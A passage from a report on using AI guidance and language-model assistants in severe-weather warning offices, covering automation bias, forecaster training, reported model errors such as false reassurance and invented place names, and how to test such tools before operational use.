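The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% rate without an aid. If pilots trusted a more reliable aid more, and so caught fewer of its errors, it would have had to be right even more often.

Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. A pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, which takes time but gives them a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, suggested that a command might be better when a pilot has to act immediately, even if it would sometimes be wrong.

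TORP, the tornado probability algorithm, is closer to a status display. It marks rotation with a colored icon, and forecasters can hover over the icon to see how strong the rotation is, whether it is strengthening and whether the radar shows possible debris. But an office that told forecasters to warn whenever TORP passed 40% would turn that probability into a command. It might be safer to use the tool to direct forecasters to look at a storm, but never to ignore one, because an unnecessary look takes part of a minute, while wrongly ignoring a storm could leave a town without a warning.

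### Explanations and confidence values

Forecasters don't seem to demand more transparency from AI than from other guidance. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues surveyed forecasters and researchers at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed for *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, and found few differences in how they judged AI and other guidance. Respondents did emphasize the need for explainable products and thorough training. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would help a forecaster reject a wrong answer.

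At the following year's testbed, forecasters used explanations while forecasting live weather. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, gave one group AI probabilities for tornadoes, hail and wind from the Warn-on-Forecast System. Forecasters in this group could click on a storm to see five of the measurements behind its probability and how they compared with those of past severe storms. A control group had the Warn-on-Forecast output without the AI probabilities or explanations.

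The group with AI made better forecasts, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed. Some participants said the explanation graphics helped them understand the model, but many barely used them, and some said they added to information overload. The AI group also reported looking at more forecast products than the control group did, although Flora and colleagues had expected the AI to save them work. Participants had about an hour to draw their first forecasts and another hour to revise them, so explanations that overloaded some participants are unlikely to fit into a five-minute pass.

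Flora and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that explanations helped mainly when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and that the effort of reading them could make people perform worse. Ideally, a forecaster would open an explanation only for a doubtful storm, but a confidently wrong answer may not look doubtful.

An explanation can also be true and still support a poor choice. In the alien experiments, every recommendation came with a reason that participants could check, yet hurried people who saw the advice first followed 59% of the poor recommendations. The reason for recommending a second-best medicine would have been valid, because the medicine treated some of the symptoms. Participants had to solve the rest of the puzzle to discover that another medicine was better.

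Confidence values are quicker to read. Bragg and colleagues included a continuously updated display of the icing system's reliability in their cockpit design, but they do not report whether it helped pilots reject wrong advice. TORP's probability also expresses confidence, and its usefulness depends on the type of error. In Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues (2023), *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment*, 18 forecasters tried TORP on live and replayed storms. Most false detections from radar clutter had probabilities of 0–20%, so forecasters could easily dismiss them. Developers added a slider that hid detections below a chosen probability, but it would also hide any real tornado that TORP had scored below that level.

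Bad wind-velocity data caused a harder problem. Large hail, for example, can contaminate the radar signal in a way that resembles rotation, and errors of this kind were more likely to produce high probabilities. TORP's probability reflects how closely the radar data resemble those of past tornadoes, so it doesn't reliably show whether the data are sound. A forecaster has to judge that from the radar itself.

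Many forecasters told Sandmæl and colleagues that they accepted false alarms more readily once they understood how certain kinds of bad data affected TORP. A forecaster who knows before the season that hail can cause errors in TORP can check for hail in seconds, without opening an explanation.

### Practice with failures

Forecasters can learn about a tool's failures by replaying past storms. In one of Sandmæl and colleagues' replays, a forecaster missed a weak tornado in a line of storms and realized it only when a report came in. TORP had given that storm a high probability compared with the others. When TORP later gave a new area of rotation 40–45%, about the same as it had given the missed tornado, the forecaster issued a warning 10–12 minutes before a second tornado formed. The forecaster said they would otherwise have waited for more evidence.

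That replay corrected under-reliance, but the same lesson could cause a commission error in the next storm if hail contamination pushed TORP to 45%. A single tornado is also weak evidence for a threshold. A good drill would therefore include storms where the tool is wrong and storms where it is right but easy to doubt, so that forecasters practice telling them apart.

Trainers also have to decide how often the tool should fail. If it is wrong in half the storms, forecasters may learn to distrust a tool that is usually right, but if failures are as rare as in real life, they may see none in an afternoon of training. The timing of failures may matter too. Swaroop and colleagues made sure the AI's first two recommendations were right, because earlier research had found that early mistakes can turn people against an AI.

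The icing study gives an indirect reason to expect drills to help, since wrong advice did more harm when pilots didn't know the conditions. But practice and instruction have a poor record of reducing automation bias, and the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong diagnoses despite 20 hours of AI training. Sandmæl and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't show that the replays made forecasters better at catching errors. A weather service could test this by planting different errors in a later replay and comparing forecasters who had done the drill with those who hadn't.

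### Keeping the skill to work without AI

Experts also need to be able to work without the tool, to check it and to manage when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether that ability changed after four centers in Poland introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous.

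Scientific American reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies during the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% during the three months after, a fall of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true figure could be quite small or very large. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

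The AI may not have caused the whole decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that detection fell most at centers where it had been highest. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are susceptible, but unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average by chance.

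The study also does not establish that doctors lost skill. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues describe a change in behavior and suggest that AI may leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused". If the doctors were simply looking less carefully, practice without AI might not be enough to restore their attention.

Still, a possible drop of this size within months is a good reason for weather services to measure unaided performance, especially when so many new forecasters may never have worked without such tools. An office could replay a storm with TORP turned off and compare each forecaster's warnings with those from earlier years. Sandmæl and colleagues' main archived cases each ran for two and a quarter hours, so one unaided replay and one with planted failures would take each forecaster about four and a half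 hours, plus discussion. A short-staffed office would struggle to spare the time, but it could at least schedule the replays in quiet weather.

### A tornado warning in five minutes

Suppose a forecaster has five minutes to review four storms. Storm A contains large hail, which has contaminated the velocity data, and TORP gives it a 55% tornado probability. Storm B has a tightening couplet and gets 45%. Storm C has weaker rotation and gets 10%, which is too low. Storm D is harmless and gets 5%.

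The forecaster begins with TORP's icons hidden. National Weather Service training allows just under two minutes to issue the warning. The other times below are illustrative.

| Start | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00:00 | Rank the storms from radar alone: B, C, A, D | 60 s |
| 7:01:00 | Turn on TORP's icons and compare | 15 s |
| 7:01:15 | Check why TORP puts A first, and find the hail contamination | 25 s |
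| 7:01:40 | Analyze B and decide to warn | 70 s |
| 7:02:50 | Issue the warning for B | 120 s |

The warning goes out at 7:04:50. If the icons had been visible from the start, the forecaster might have gone straight to A and warned for the wrong storm. Ranking the storms first also put C on the list. A forecaster who had already seen its 10% might have left it off. The forecaster identified the contamination in 25 seconds only because of earlier training.

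In the testbed, TORP sometimes led forecasters to examine a storm sooner than they would have otherwise. Hiding the icons here delays that prompt by up to a minute. With a dozen storms, ranking them unaided would take too long, so the forecaster would probably do better to leave the icons on.

There isn't enough time to view explanation graphics for all four storms. At 15 seconds each, they would take a minute, nearly all the time available for analyzing B. Waiting for another full radar scan would also take too long. A scan took about 4.5 minutes in the conventional setting that Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus (2012) tested, although their experimental radar took only 43 seconds. The average lead time for weak tornadoes was 12.5 minutes in 2008–2012 (Heinselman, 2013), so waiting 4.5 minutes would use more than a third of it.

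Forecasters told Sandmæl and colleagues that they would not need to wait for one more scan if TORP's output matched their own judgment. Warning sooner could save lives, but TORP's probability can't fully replace the new evidence from another scan, because TORP calculates that probability from radar data the forecaster already has.

Storm C has to wait for the next pass. If C produces a tornado at 7:04, the forecaster will still be proofreading the warning for B, and only a colleague already watching C could have warned in time.

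## Can language-model assistants be trusted in a warning office?

Having an assistant draft the warning for one storm could free a forecaster to look at another, but on current evidence this would be risky unless software checked the draft. Language models sometimes invent details, leave out hazards or describe a threatened area as calm, and their wrong sentences read as smoothly as their right ones. They are better suited to first drafts of longer discussions, which a forecaster has time to compare with the data. Researchers have mostly tested these assistants without forecasters, so there is little evidence of how many such errors forecasters would catch.

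### Where weather services use them

The National Weather Service already publishes AI translations of some forecasts, watches and warnings in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the service's forecast offices were taking part by December 2025. The translations do not go out through the emergency alert systems for broadcasters and mobile phones.

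Translation is one of the easier tasks to check, because the forecaster's original contains every fact the translation should include. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program sends each translation through a second automatic pass.

Drafting a storm report is harder. The National Weather Service's *Automating Draft Local Storm Reports (LSRs) using Generative AI* (2025) describes a prototype that would gather evidence of storm damage from news, social media and public submissions, then draft a report with a confidence score for a forecaster to finish. An early test prompt told the model to distinguish when an event happened from when someone reported it. If the model confused the two, a tornado that struck at 7:10 could be recorded as striking at 7:25, when the storm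 was already miles away.

In Britain, the Met Office and Amazon Web Services tried using AI to draft the Shipping Forecast, a tightly formatted bulletin for sailors. *The promising potential of vision language models* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025) compared the drafts with forecasters' text word by word. A language model given a written summary of the weather data scored 62%. A vision-language model, which can also process images, scored 52% when given the data as short videos.

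The vision model's main problem was leaving words out. For sea state, 89% of the words it wrote matched the forecasters', but it produced only 44% of the words they used. Word matching also doesn't measure how serious an omission is. A draft that said "rough" where the forecaster wrote "very rough" would match half the forecaster's words and could still put a small boat in danger. The Met Office says it has no current plans to use AI to produce the operational Shipping Forecast.

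MetOcean's *Weather forecasts using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2025) announced that a language model would write the public forecasts on Weathermap, a New Zealand website, for the first two days at six places, including Auckland and Wellington.

### Right data, wrong text

A language model summarizing a perfect forecast can still leave out a region or contradict the data. A weather model may get Georgia's rain wrong, but it can't leave Georgia out, because it calculates a value for every grid square.

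In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write national forecast discussions. They gave the models a reconstruction of the weather that followed instead of a forecast, so forecast errors could not explain mistakes in the text. A sample from their highest-scoring model correctly identified a threat of severe storms and flash floods in the southern Plains, but it described the Southeast as stable and largely dry when the National Weather Service's discussion had forecast a severe-weather threat there. This dangerous error came after several good sentences, so a forecaster who checked only the first few could have missed it.

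In the best-documented incident at a weather service, the National Weather Service's Missoula office posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, in January 2026 on a map that included two nonexistent places, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed the office had used generative AI to make the base map. The office published the post on a Saturday and deleted it on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. According to Gizmodo, the replacement still looked AI-generated but had fewer errors.

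The consequences were probably small, because the map showed only a 10% chance of high winds and the AI had not made the forecast. But someone reading a tornado map with false place names might be unable to tell whether they were in danger. A November 2025 map from the Rapid City office also had misspelled place names and carried the logo of Google's Gemini model, though the service did not confirm that AI had made it. The service told the Post that it does not commonly use AI for public-facing content but does not prohibit it.

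Errors can also enter after the forecast leaves the weather office. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that a county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring extreme winds to Alabama, and that the graphic was inaccurate. Bittle heard this second-hand from Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, who heard it from a meteorologist.

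### When an assistant cannot see the alert

An assistant may also falsely reassure people because it never received data about the danger. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) reports an example from tests of Stormwise, an assistant that advises the public on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, a version without access to official alerts stated that there were none, although two were in force.

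The full version of Stormwise looks up a location's current weather and active National Weather Service alerts, then passes them to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model receives each alert's headline, severity, urgency and area, but not its full text. It must return a main concern, a severity rating, steps to take and its reasoning.

Fadurudeen recorded real alerts and conditions over four days in October 2026 and turned them into 117 cases to replay. An alert was active in 69 cases, 32 covered quiet US locations, and 16 covered locations outside the US. Fadurudeen ran each case through several versions of the system. The "neutral" prompt omitted the full system's instructions on what to do when there were no alerts.

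| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet case | Alarm rated moderate or higher on a quiet case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with alerts | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to disclose the gap | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

A fifth version received only a question about how to prepare in a given place. In every alert case, it replied with a question about what the user was preparing for.

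All of the false reassurance was less blunt than in Tucson. The responses described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but did not claim that no alert existed. Without alerts, the model reassured people in 38% of the dangerous cases and raised some alarm in 97% of the quiet ones, so its tone was a poor guide to the danger.

Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not reduce false reassurance. The model admitted this in 12 of 69 responses, but 31 others were falsely reassuring, compared with 26 without the instruction. That increase could be due to chance. Still, the result gives developers no reason to think that such an instruction can replace the missing data.

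Supplying the alerts removed the false reassurance, but the model still raised false alarms on quiet days. With the neutral prompt, it did so in 28 of 32 cases (87.5%), though nearly always at the lowest level. Fadurudeen then added one sentence from the full system's prompt, which tells the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency, and false alarms fell to 10. Removing the same sentence from the full prompt produced only one false alarm. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and developers can't assume that an edit that is harmless in one prompt will be harmless in another.

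The full system had two other faults that could matter in a warning office. It did not check whether an alert was real or a test, and all ten tsunami cases in an earlier version of the dataset turned out to be test messages. It also limited the length of its answers, and four requests failed, three of them during alerts, probably because complicated situations needed almost all of the permitted length. An assistant with this fault is most likely to return nothing when the weather is most complicated.

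### How far to trust the zero

The full system gave false reassurance in none of its 66 responses, but Fadurudeen judged that only 58 dealt with the alert correctly. Three others downplayed it, four addressed a different hazard and one gave no real answer. The statistical uncertainty also allows a true false-reassurance rate of up to 5.5%.

Fadurudeen built the system and was the only person who labeled the responses. In the first round, Fadurudeen labeled 6 of the 66 as falsely reassuring, but then wrote more detailed categories and no longer counted those six as falsely reassuring because they had named the alert or hazard. The new categories are reasonable, but it would have been better if someone else had written them before seeing any results.

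The cases were also milder than the emergencies that matter most, with no alerts of the highest severity and essentially no tornado or hurricane alerts. The computer collecting the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. All the results come from one language model.

The study gives a strong reason to distrust automated scoring. A keyword search found only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring responses that Fadurudeen identified by hand. The keyword results also showed false reassurance falling from 22% to 6% with the disclosure instruction, but the hand labels showed no reduction.

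Forecasters issue warnings themselves, so an assistant is unlikely to mislead them about whether one exists, but it could mislead them about other data. Suppose a radar feed stops at 6:50 and a forecaster asks the assistant at 7:00 whether any other storm needs attention. If the assistant relies on the old scan and says nothing looks threatening, the forecaster may leave storm C for later, which would be an omission error. A forecaster can check the radar display, which a member of the public usually can't, but a reassuring answer makes them less likely to do so. The 38% figure does not apply to warning offices, which would use different data, questions and prompts.

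### Drafts that sound like a forecaster

US forecast offices explain their reasoning in texts called Area Forecast Discussions. Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *AFDBench*, collected 7,732 of them from 13 offices and tested whether language models could write similar ones from the output of Google's WeatherNext 2. They scored the drafts in three ways:

- Accuracy is the share of the two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the draft.
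- Style is the share of the technical words in the forecaster's text, from a list of 11 such as "trough" and "advection", that also appear in the draft.
- Grounding checks the draft against the weather data: whether any number is close to the input temperature, and whether the wind direction and type of pressure system are right.

A good score on any of these measures would be weak evidence that a draft was safe to publish. Suppose the forecaster wrote "gusts of 30 to 40 mph and highs near 50", and the draft had "gusts near 50 mph and highs of 30 to 40". The draft would score 100% for accuracy because it contains all three numbers. The grounding score could similarly match a wind speed of 68 mph to a temperature of 68°F.

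Singh and colleagues tested three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Hermes-3, which is based on Llama 3.1. All scored 13–14% on accuracy. The models received the forecast for only one six-hour period, while the forecasters' discussions covered several days, so the low scores don't mean that the rest of the models' numbers were invented. Further training of the Qwen model raised its style score from 0.32 to 0.62 and its grounding score from 0.88 to 0.94, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. Because the drafts sounded much more professional while their numbers were no closer to the forecasters', a forecaster who relied on awkward wording to spot a bad draft would lose that clue.

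Larger models also have trouble putting weather in the right place. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) introduces a score for whether a discussion places high- and low-pressure systems correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given maps of the forecast, scored 0.20 for individual offices, the same as a baseline that ignored the forecast and reused a random old discussion from the same office and month. A smaller model trained on past discussions reached 0.26. However, a different language model, acting as a judge, gave Gemini's discussions the highest marks of any system tested. The placement score depends on keywords and covers only pressure systems, so it may miss good descriptions in unusual wording.

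In one case, a model described a trough over the Southeast where the forecast had a ridge, the opposite pattern. The UVA Environmental Institute's *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) notes that conventional text-similarity measures did not clearly rate that discussion as worse.

Human review has limits too. Yu and colleagues asked three meteorologists whether each of 100 claims was supported by another text, contradicted by it or neither. Any two of them agreed on only 46–57% of the claims, though they rarely gave opposite answers. They had no deadline and only had to compare texts, whereas a forecaster reviewing a draft would have to check it against radar, model output and observations, perhaps while storms were developing.

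### Assistants that run tools

Some assistants choose which data to examine and produce a forecast themselves. In *AgentCaster*, Chen (2025) asked language models to forecast tornado risk across the US 12–36 hours ahead. The models could request weather maps and vertical profiles of the atmosphere, then had to draw areas of different risk. Chen compared their forecasts with those of the Storm Prediction Center, which issues the National Weather Service's severe-storm outlooks, for 40 days in March and April 2025.

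The main score measures how well the predicted risk areas overlap with areas derived from later tornado reports. The task is hard even for the human forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, who scored 18.3%. The best of 12 model configurations, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 8.5%. Its risk areas were centered an average of 358 km from the right place, compared with 182 km for the forecasters. It overestimated the maximum risk on 67% of days, compared with 40% for the forecasters. The other models included versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and o3.

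GPT-5's score fell with more reasoning, to 3.5% at the highest reasoning setting. It produced a valid forecast on only 30 days at that setting, compared with 39 at the lowest, so the scores are based on slightly different sets of days.

A high score would show that a model could make a good outlook for the following day, but not that it could decide on a warning from live radar or describe the threat accurately in words. Bigger outbreaks also count for more, and the three most dangerous days carry about 44% of the total weight, so a model's performance on a single day can change the ranking. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.

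*SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of warning work. Its benchmark, SIREN-Bench, has 600 questions across 19 tasks, based on extreme weather in the US in 2021. The tasks include identifying a hazard, predicting where it will go, estimating damage and writing public instructions. The paper tested Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each with several sets of tools.

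In tests by Ni and colleagues, the best overall score on the individual tasks was 0.443 out of 1. With Qwen, the score for warning and response decisions rose from 0.25 to 0.55 when the assistant could build statistical models from past events. On the 24 questions that required a whole chain of steps, from identifying the hazard to choosing a response, the best score was 0.379. The weakest step was predicting how the event would develop, at 0.167. The assistants they built returned a valid answer to at least 99.7% of the individual questions, so getting an answer was almost no sign that it was right.

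The scoring rules make even a high score hard to interpret. For a numerical answer, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + |\hat{y}-y|/|y|}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the assistant's answer and $y$ is the correct one. If a tornado injured 20 people, an answer of 40 scores 0.5, but so does an answer of zero. For most written answers, the score counts how many essential points appear and does not subtract anything for false ones. A warning with every correct instruction and one invented evacuation route could get full marks. A high score would show that an assistant knew much of what a warning should contain, but an office would still need to know how often it added something dangerous.

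### Checks on drafted text

Software can do much of the checking that a hurried forecaster can't. Suppose an assistant drafts a short update at 7:00.

| Draft | What the software finds | What the forecaster should see |
|---|---|---|
| "Gusts reached 60 mph at the airport" | The station measured 40 mph today and 60 mph yesterday | The number highlighted, with links to both readings |
| "Rotation in storm B is weak" | The latest radar scan is from 6:40 | "Radar data 20 minutes old" |
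| No mention of storm C | Storm C has an active warning | "Active warning missing from draft" |
| "No flooding has been reported" | The river-gauge feed failed at 6:15 | "No river data since 6:15", in place of the sentence |

Each factual statement should link to the exact reading, radar scan or forecast behind it, because a forecaster with two minutes can't search a page of data. A link doesn't prove that the record supports the statement, so the software should also match every number by quantity, unit, place and time. If it matched only the digits, it could accept yesterday's 60 mph gust as today's, just as AFDBench's accuracy score accepts a wind speed in place of a temperature. The software should also check place names against an official list, which would have caught the false place name "Whata Bod".

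These checks cover only what the draft contains, so the software also has to look for omissions, which it can do by comparing the draft with the list of active warnings and the storms that other tools have flagged. It should remove test alerts before they reach the assistant. A second language model could look for contradictions, but it shouldn't be the only check. In Yu and colleagues' sample, the judge model identified the false statement about the Southeast but then accepted a summary that repeated it.

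It may be safer not to let a language model write the text of a tornado warning. Steele and colleagues point out that simple rules can turn data into text when the conversion is easy to specify. A fixed template filled with the forecaster's choices can't invent a wind speed, though it will repeat any mistake in those choices.

The software should show the age of the data next to each statement that depends on it and set a maximum age for each source. Twenty minutes is a long time for radar, which may complete four scans in that period, but not for a global model that runs every six hours. If the data is older than the limit, the software should withhold the statement until the forecaster has checked a newer source.

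Statements that nothing is happening need the most care because there may be no record to link to. "No flooding has been reported" could mean that the gauges are normal, that nobody has checked them, or that the feed has failed. The software should display these as different states and set them directly from the data feeds, not through the language model. In Fadurudeen's tests, the model usually failed to mention that it couldn't see the alerts, even when told to.

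## What testing should come before operational use?

A weather service can test an AI tool in five steps: score it on past weather, score it on extreme events its developers left out of training, have forecasters use it on replayed storms, run it live without letting it influence decisions, and finally put it to limited operational use. None of the three main studies with working forecasters gave them deliberately wrong guidance, which is a serious gap. Dangerous events are so rare that even a full season of live use gives only a rough idea of how often a tool will miss them.

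| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Accuracy over many events, by hazard and region | How forecasters will use the tool |
| Withheld extreme events | Whether the model can forecast an extreme it never learned from | How often it will fail, because there are few such events |
| Replay with forecasters | Whether decisions improve, and whether forecasters catch errors | Behavior when lives depend on the warning |
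| Live running without influence | Delays, outages and accuracy in new weather | Any effect on decisions |
| Limited operational use | Decisions under real pressure | The rate of rare failures, unless it lasts for years |

### Scoring on past data

A model's score on past data means little if its training data included the answers. This problem, called leakage, can be hard to spot. Suppose a developer collects thousands of radar scans and sets aside every tenth one for testing. A storm scanned every five minutes for an hour contributes 12 scans, so almost every test scan has a very similar scan in the training data. The tool can then score well by recognizing individual storms. Developers can avoid this by setting aside whole storms or, better, whole years.

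Biegert and colleagues tested their AI models on 2022 because none of the models had trained on that year. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) chose the public test cases in *Extreme Weather Bench* from 2020 to 2024 for the same reason. They acknowledge that some recent models train on the complete ERA5 archive, which includes those years. The cases therefore don't test how well those models forecast weather they haven't trained on.

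Leakage can also come from tuning a tool on the test data. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined warnings from 2018 and suggested that forecasters use a TORP value of 30–40% as a guide. An office should check that range on another year before adopting it. The check should also include storms that had no warning, since a study of warnings can't show how many other tornadoes the threshold would have caught.

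A fair comparison scores every model on the same cases. Suppose model A has an average track error of 30 miles on eight easy storms and 80 miles on two hard ones, or 40 miles overall. Model B has an average error of 35 miles on the easy storms and produces no forecast for the hard ones. A is more accurate on the eight storms that both forecast, but its overall average is worse than B's because it includes the hard storms. Biegert and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 708 start times, grid and record thresholds for every model.

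The test should also use only what forecasters would have had by their deadline. For hurricane forecasts, that rules out the newest GFS run, which arrives too late. Starting an AI model from a reanalysis can also give it an unfair advantage, because a reanalysis may include observations that arrived after the forecast was due. Biegert and colleagues therefore started all their models from the operational analysis. They acknowledge that scoring against the same analysis slightly favored the physics-based model.

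Results for one hazard or region may not apply to another. In McGovern and colleagues' tests, AI models placed atmospheric rivers more accurately than HRES in North America but performed poorly in Europe and Australia, though those regions had fewer cases. During the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, ECMWF's AI model predicted the highest temperature better than HRES at every lead time, but no AI model predicted overnight lows better than HRES. Hot nights make heat waves deadlier because people can't cool down, so a test that scored only the daily maximum would have missed an important weakness.

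The observations used to score a tool need checking too. Holiday and colleagues found that a smaller share of tornado warnings verified in sparsely populated areas than in densely populated ones. They see this as evidence that population influences warning decisions, but tornadoes may also be reported less often where fewer people live. If so, some apparent false alarms in sparsely populated areas were correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported, and a tool scored on the same reports would look worse there than it is.

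Finally, the weather service should choose its score before seeing the results. One score that Biegert and colleagues used penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. That could suit a port that loses money whenever it closes, but it would be a poor choice for tornado warnings, because a missed tornado can kill people.

### Withholding famous extreme events

Nath and Palmer (2026) argue in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?* that AI models need more rigorous testing before public agencies adopt them widely. Researchers at Oxford propose that developers leave an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events out of training and use them only for testing. Events would qualify if they broke a record or were highly unusual, whether or not anyone had forecast them well. Nath suggests Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, and England's Great Storm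 of 1987. Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather* gives the Pacific Northwest heat wave as another example.

The proposal would give every developer the same difficult test, but leaving one storm out of the training data doesn't remove others like it. UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* explains that FourCastNet could forecast strong hurricanes as long as its training data included similar ones from somewhere in the world. Forecasting Sandy without having trained on it is still a useful test, because forecasters often face events that are new to their region, but it doesn't show that a model could forecast a storm stronger than any on record. To test that, developers would have to remove every storm above a certain strength from the training data.

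A hurricane's track and intensity also need separate scores. Sun and colleagues point out that tracks depend largely on background winds, which are not rare even around a rare storm. A model might therefore accurately forecast the path of a hurricane withheld from its training data and still badly underestimate the storm's winds. Sandy would be a harder track test than most because of its unusual turn west into the coast.

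The proposal would be expensive to carry out because developers can't reliably remove Sandy's influence from a model already trained on it, so they would have to retrain the model. To test a ten-day forecast of Sandy's landfall fairly, they would also have to withhold at least the ten days before landfall. Withholding extreme events would leave the model with fewer examples of them, and AI models already have too few. A developer could train a second version for operations with the events restored, but forecasters would then be using a model that hadn't been tested this way.

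It may also be hard to check that developers have followed the rules. Physics World reports that some of the newest models from large technology companies are not publicly available, so outsiders can't run their own tests. Even an honest developer knows what Sandy did, and might keep adjusting a model's design until it forecast Sandy correctly. Storms that occur after a developer has frozen a model are safer test cases. Older storms can still be useful, but a single one chosen by the developer is weak evidence. Nvidia, for example, tested its Atlas model on Storm Dennis, which the model hadn't trained on, according to Fast Company Middle East.

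Testing only on disasters would also fail to reveal false alarms, so McGovern and colleagues include "marginal" days, when the weather was less extreme. AI models generally predicted too much severe thunderstorm weather on those days.

Artificial storms could supplement the real ones. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the paper's weather model, the altered storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower, making it more intense. A weather service could run its AI and physics-based models on storms like this and investigate where they disagree. But nobody can know which forecast is right, because the storm never happened. The paper's model was also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

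### Replaying storms with forecasters

Scores for the tool alone can't show what forecasters will do with it. *Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions* (Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus, 2012) measured forecasters' decisions directly, though it tested faster radar, not AI. Twelve National Weather Service forecasters worked in six pairs on a 45-minute replay of two rotating storms, one of which produced a tornado lasting about three minutes. Three pairs received a new scan every 43 seconds, and the other three received scans from the same radar data every 4.5 minutes, so only the timing differed.

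The table shows how long before the tornado each pair issued its tornado warning. One pair of each kind took part each week.

| Week | Scan every 43 seconds | Scan every 4.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18.6 minutes | 0 minutes |
| B | Missed; warned about 3 minutes too late | 4.6 minutes |
| C | 11.5 minutes, plus a false alarm on the other storm | 0 minutes |

Faster scans seem to have helped in two of the three weeks, but the pairs differed in other ways. In week A, the pair with slower scans decided to warn much earlier but spent about six minutes struggling with the software. Heinselman and colleagues estimate that without that delay, the pair would have had about six minutes of lead time. They also attribute the differences to experience, confidence and willingness to risk a miss, and they don't claim that their 12 forecasters represent the profession.

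The forecasters' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In week B, both members of the pair that missed the tornado felt more confident than usual, while the pair that warned in time felt less confident than usual about the event. A survey taken after the replay could easily have rated the wrong pair higher.

All the forecasters also knew that a replay probably contained something worth warning about. A follow-up study by Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues, *Simulated NWS Tornado Warning Decisions Using Rapid-Scan Radar Data*, reduced this problem because two of its four cases had no tornado. Twelve forecasters worked alone with fast scans and gave an average of 21 minutes' warning. For 11 of them, fewer than half of the warnings were false alarms. But nobody worked the cases with slower scans, so it is unclear how much of that lead time came from the radar. Bowden, Heinselman and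 colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Phased Array Radar Data on Forecaster Performance*, again used a control group, this time for hail and wind.

The 2021 evaluation of TORP mostly collected forecasters' opinions. Over three weeks, Sandmæl and colleagues had 18 forecasters work remotely in pairs, discuss TORP with the researchers and answer surveys. All 18 rated its ability to detect tornadoes as good or very good, and 94% said it increased their confidence in warning situations. In 71% of answers to the surveys after each case, forecasters said TORP had increased lead time.

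Some forecasters issued simulated warnings, but no group worked without TORP for comparison, so the 71% isn't a measured improvement. The researchers said they wanted feedback and were not running a controlled experiment. They changed the display during the three weeks in response to comments, which helped develop the tool but made the weeks harder to compare. The evaluation did reveal faults that the developers then fixed, including several detections for one tornado in some storms and none in others.

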